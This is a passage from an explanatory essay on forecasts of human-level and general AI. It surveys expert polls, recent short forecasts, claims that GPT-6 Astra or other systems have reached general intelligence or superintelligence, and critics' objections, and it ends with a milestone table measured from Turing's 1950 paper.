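In most surveys, researchers estimate the year by which human-level AI has a 50 percent chance of existing. Timelines Wiki lists several of these surveys, each with its own definition of human-level AI. The four groups of experts whom Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 together gave it a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. Among 738 machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2059. That survey's definition was much more demanding, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

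Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date in AI Impacts' surveys moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. The expected wait fell by about eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years were the time that passed between the surveys.

Both survey estimates, 2040 and 2059, fall between the even-chance dates calculated from the twelve goals, which are 2038 using the period since 2012 and 2078 using the whole period. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because many estimates would fall within a 40-year range. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

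Experts have not always predicted earlier dates than non-experts. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, people outside the field saw a 90 percent chance that computers would do human jobs as well as humans by 2060. For the same chance, AI experts gave 2109 and robotics experts gave 2118. In a 2016 survey of fellows of the main American AI society, none of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence, an intellect well beyond any human's, within ten years. A quarter said it would never come.

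Some recent forecasts are much shorter. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away. A goal has about a 2 percent chance of being met within 18 months at the rate for the whole period, and about 8 percent at the rate since 2012. Turner could still be right, but past waits give his forecast little support, so the case for it has to rest on what current systems can do.

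### Claims that it has already arrived

Depending on the definition, the wait for general intelligence may already be over. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that it had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They separate how many things a system can do from how well it does them. By this distinction, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they wrote badly. On this view, Turing's wait was at most 73 years.

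Stronger claims followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of general intelligence, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim, much as IBM had with its checkers program in 1962.

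The best evidence for OpenAI's claim that we've entered the AGI era is that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But ARC Prize does not accept this as proof of general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result, unlike most situations people deal with.

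The Navier–Stokes proof of the same month came from a more capable internal model, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

Two researchers who helped to popularise the idea of general intelligence remain unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person does, instead of needing the whole internet. Bach's standard is stricter than most because it also covers how a machine acquires its skills, so a machine could do all the cognitive work that people do and still not meet it.

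In November 2026 Elon Musk went further and announced that superintelligence was here. A mathematician at Anthropic had said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. Even if the proof is correct, it is one achievement in one field. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that machines still can't drive everywhere without supervision, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained. Readers quoted by NDTV objected that the teenager has had 17 years of experience before the first lesson, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

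LeCun's examples count heavily against a machine that is supposed to do everything people do, but much less against Turing's goal, which covered only purely intellectual fields. The harder objections for that goal are that current systems are uneven and that nobody has tested one across the full range of intellectual work. Gary Marcus, a critic of current methods, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, have proposed ten very different tasks as a partial remedy. They would accept success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

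The row below uses Turing's version of the goal. The last three columns are in years, and the first two of those apply only if language models already counted as a credible demonstration in 2023.

| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P1–A1 | P2–A1 | P1–A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 1950, Turing's paper | 1959, Good's forecast | No agreed test | 2023, language models (disputed) | No agreed test | Not established | 73 | 64 | More than 76 |
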